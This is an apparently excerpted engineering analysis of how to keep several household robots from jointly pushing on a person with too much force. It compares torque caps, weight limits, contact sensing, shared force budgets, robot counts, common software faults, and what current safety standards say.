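Trials with Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, show how much more force a robot may need. Mohiuddin and colleagues had Spot pull on an oven door with a constant added force, which they raised in steps. The door stayed shut at 20 N. At 40 N the gripper got stuck, and at 50 N the door opened and closed again. At 60 N it opened, but the robot hit its safety limit and stopped. When the researchers instead varied the force over time, following their system's prediction from a video, Spot opened the door in eight of nine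 attempts, but the peak force at the gripper still averaged 67 N in those eight.

Many of these tasks need the peak force only briefly. A refrigerator door resists most at the start, because a magnetic seal holds it shut. The drawer with a catch took 34 to 39 N to free and then no more than 2 N to slide. A designer could set a low force limit and let the robot exceed it for the first centimetre or two. This wouldn't work for the spring-loaded door, which resists throughout its swing.

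How hard a drawer hits a hand depends partly on whether the robot reduces its pull once the catch releases. Mohiuddin and colleagues simulated a 4 kg drawer with a 36 N catch and put a model of a human hand in its path. When the robot kept pulling at the peak force, the freed drawer sped up and struck the hand with 272 N. When the force followed the drawer's resistance, the hand received 39 N. A stiffer controller, which held the drawer closer to its planned motion, reduced the 272 N to 91 N. So capping the robot's pull at about 40 N would not by itself protect a hand, because the drawer builds up energy as it moves.

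### Limits in the joints and in the robot's weight

A cap on joint torque is most useful when one robot has a wall behind it and its elbows are well bent. It has problems with straight arms and pushes from the body, and it doesn't account for what other robots are doing. Dividing the cap by the number of robots in the largest group that might ever form would fix the last problem, but it would leave each robot too weak for the oven even when it was alone in the house.

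A designer can also limit the robots' weight. To keep their combined force within 140 N on this floor, all the robots in the room could weigh at most 28.5 kg in total. Four robots could then weigh 7.1 kg each, which is hardly enough for a machine that has to reach a worktop and carry laundry.

Slippery soles would have the same effect without making the robots lighter. Four 30 kg robots would slip at a combined 140 N if their soles had a friction coefficient of 0.12, which is lower than that of rubber on the most slippery soapy tile. But such robots would have trouble walking, and they would need at least 43 cm to stop from 1 m/s. Realistic changes to weight and soles can lower the combined force, but not to the chest limit.

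Even so, a force limit that comes from the robot's body, unlike a setting, cannot be switched off. When Kemp and colleagues switched off Stretch's force limits, the force at which the robot tips stayed the same. But a support behind the robot, a heavy load in its arms or a second robot removes much of this protection.

### Sensing the contact

A robot that measures contact on its body can use its full strength for housework and stop only when it touches someone. Detecting contact doesn't always require special skin. Kemp and colleagues had the Stretch robot detect it from the current its motors drew. It could open drawers by feel, extending its arm until it touched the front of the drawer, lowering the arm until it met the handle and then pulling.

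In the wardrobe example, none of the robots touches the person, so their sensors measure the force on the wardrobe, including the part that overcomes friction with the floor. Each of the two robots pushes with about 118 N while sliding the wardrobe across the room, and with up to 147 N when it pins the person. A limit of 140 N per robot would stop them only near the end of that rise, and a limit of 100 N would prevent them from moving the wardrobe at all.

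The increase in force reveals the person's presence. Jain and Kemp applied this idea to doors. They built a statistical model of the force that a type of door normally needs at each angle, and their robots stopped when the measured force no longer fitted it. This method detected locked doors and collisions with a rigid obstacle sooner and at lower forces than two simpler methods did. It also worked the first time a robot opened a particular door. Jain and Kemp suggest that a similar comparison could help a robot distinguish a door that is opening properly from one that is pressing on a person.

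The robots could apply this to the wardrobe by measuring the force needed to slide it over the first few centimetres, then setting their limit 40 N higher. With 235 N of friction, the limit would be 275 N, and no more than 40 N would reach the person in a slow push. The method fails if the friction drops. If the wardrobe moved from a rug onto smooth boards, where it needed only 150 N, the same limit would let up to 125 N reach the person. The robots would have to keep updating their estimate without mistaking a person's resistance for a rougher floor.

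With four robots, the allowance is only 10 N each. A single robot might easily miss a change that small, particularly if the others shifted their share of the load at the same time. The robots would detect the person more reliably if they added up their readings.

### A shared force budget

Robots that exchange readings can also share a limit. The household could set a total of 140 N for four robots in a room and let them divide it according to their tasks. One could use 60 N to open a spring-loaded door, leaving 80 N for the other three. This suits ordinary housework better than a fixed 35 N each, because several robots seldom need their peak force at the same time.

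Each robot would need to estimate its share before starting. The predictions that Mohiuddin and colleagues make from video could help, with an average error of 4.8 N in their main tests, though some errors on kitchen appliances were larger. The system predicted 38 N for a dishwasher that needed 49 N, and 34 N for a refrigerator that needed 26 N. The low prediction would leave a robot unable to open the dishwasher, while the high one would only reduce the force available to the other robots.

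The robots need to divide the permitted force among themselves before contact. If a wardrobe moves at 10 cm/s into a chest with a stiffness of 25 N per millimetre, the force rises by 250 N in a tenth of a second, as long as the robots can supply it. The force could therefore reach the permitted limit during a short delay on the home's wireless network. A lost connection is easier to handle. Each robot could have a basic share of 35 N and receive more for only a second or two at a time, so it would return to 35 N whenever the messages stopped.

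Deciding which forces to add together is harder. Two robots on the same side of a table combine their push, while two on opposite sides squeeze it. When robots push in single file, only the front one touches the object, but it delivers the force of the whole line. A cautious system would assume that every robot in the room is pushing on the same person. That would be simple and safe, but it would often stop one robot from working because of what another was doing across the room.

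A shared budget also requires every robot to stay within its share. If one of the four pushed until it slipped while the others kept to 35 N, the total would be 252 N. Robots from different makers would need a common way to report their forces, and each maker would have to trust the others' measurements.

### Limiting the number of robots

The household could instead limit how many robots work together. Two robots can still move the wardrobe, and the person behind it bears 59 N in a slow push. Anyone can check this limit by counting the robots, which isn't possible with a torque setting or a network message.

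Two robots can still press directly on a person with 294 N, so the rule limits the total force without making it harmless. It also removes part of the reason for owning several robots, because heavier furniture would need a third or a fourth. The rule is more reliable if the household owns only two robots, because a software fault can't add a third, although a neighbour or a moving company might bring one. If the household owns four and relies on software to keep two of them away, the rule is another software setting that a fault could override.

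### When the same fault affects every robot

Robots in the same home are likely to come from the same maker, run the same software and receive the same updates, so their safeguards may fail together more often than independent ones would. If each of four robots had a one in a thousand chance of losing its force cap, and the failures were independent, all four would lose it at once about one time in a trillion. If the failures all came from the same faulty update, the chance of all four losing it would be one in a thousand.

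An intruder might cause the same failure on purpose. For *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), researchers assessed the security of the Unitree G1, a humanoid already on sale. They took it apart, examined its software and monitored its network traffic. They found some sophisticated protection, including two layers of encryption, but also critical vulnerabilities. They concluded that a humanoid could leak data from its surroundings and serve as a base for attacks on other systems.

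The problem is not confined to one model. *SoK* (2025), a review of 39 attacks and 35 defences, assessed three humanoids and found systemic vulnerabilities. Its analysis of how one weakness can lead to another suggests that attackers could bypass safety functions. Developers had concentrated on protecting applications and left more basic parts of the system exposed. It is therefore unwise to assume that the force caps in a group of identical robots would fail one at a time, although these findings don't mean that every humanoid's cap is easy to remove.

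For each limit, the table gives the largest total push possible on the example's open floor. The totals include every robot's full push, because a safety engineer has to allow for a well-coordinated group. The software limits are assumed to cover the whole body when they work.

| Limit | Total push when it works | Total push after a software fault in every robot |
|---|---|---|
| Four robots, no limit beyond grip | 589 N | 589 N |
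| Four robots, software cap of 35 N each | 140 N | 589 N |
| Four robots, sensors that stop each at 140 N | 560 N | 589 N |
| Four robots, shared budget of 140 N | 140 N | 589 N |
| Four robots, clutches that slip at 60 N each with bent arms | 240 N with bent arms | 240 N with bent arms, 589 N with the body |
| Four robots of 15 kg each | 294 N | 294 N |
| Only two robots in the home | 294 N | 294 N |

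The software cap and the shared budget keep the total force within the chest limit, but a fault common to all the robots disables both. The robots' low weight and small number still limit the force after such a fault, but only to twice the permitted level. Setting the clutches at 35 N would reduce the total to 140 N for pushes with bent arms, but the robots could no longer open an oven, and the clutches would not limit pushes with the hips.

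Keeping robots few and light limits their force less effectively when they can brace themselves. A 30 kg robot with legs just strong enough to stand on one bent knee could push with about 589 N if it braced both feet against a wall. If the same fault affected two such robots, they could together push with almost 1,200 N. Halving the robots' weight would help only if the maker also fitted them with weaker legs.

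Buying robots from different makers would make a common fault less likely, but it would also make a shared budget harder to set up. Another option is protection outside the robots. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, lists force limits as one possible measure, along with light curtains, laser scanners and limits on the robot's range of motion, and leaves the choice or combination to a risk assessment. A scanner covering the space behind the wardrobe doesn't share the robots' software, so it could still detect the person if that software failed. But it would need a way to stop the motors without going through the faulty software. Cutting the power would do that, but the four 30 kg robots could then fall on someone nearby.

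### Groups of robots in safety standards

A brief web search found no standard, regulator or author that sets a limit on the combined force of several force-limited robots, though a fuller search of regulators' documents and the research literature might find one. The descriptions of force limiting found in the brief search concern a single robot. NIST, the US standards institute, describes power and force limiting as a function that stops a robot when its contact with a person exceeds a force or pressure limit. In the wardrobe example, this function could be working on every robot and never be triggered.

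The permitted values could apply to a group of robots as well as to one. Researchers derived them by pressing on volunteers until it hurt, and the force at which a chest starts to hurt doesn't depend on how many machines supply it. An engineer could also use the usual test on a group, by putting the force-measuring instrument between the wardrobe and the wall and reading the total while all the robots push.

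The closest provision is in a technical report on testing force-limited robots, listed by the European standards catalogue StandICT.eu. It warns that such a robot is not safe "out of the box", because it is only one component of an application. On that reasoning, a company that installs four robots around one workbench should assess the force of all four together. The report doesn't call for its tests where people and robots don't work together, so it wouldn't require them for a team of robots that moves furniture only in empty rooms.

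This reasoning is harder to apply in a home. A factory has an engineer who designs the application and reassesses it when something changes. A family that buys a second robot, perhaps from another maker, changes the application without anyone reassessing it. Each maker could test its own robot alone, find that it stays within 140 N and have no reason to know that another robot will be pushing beside it.
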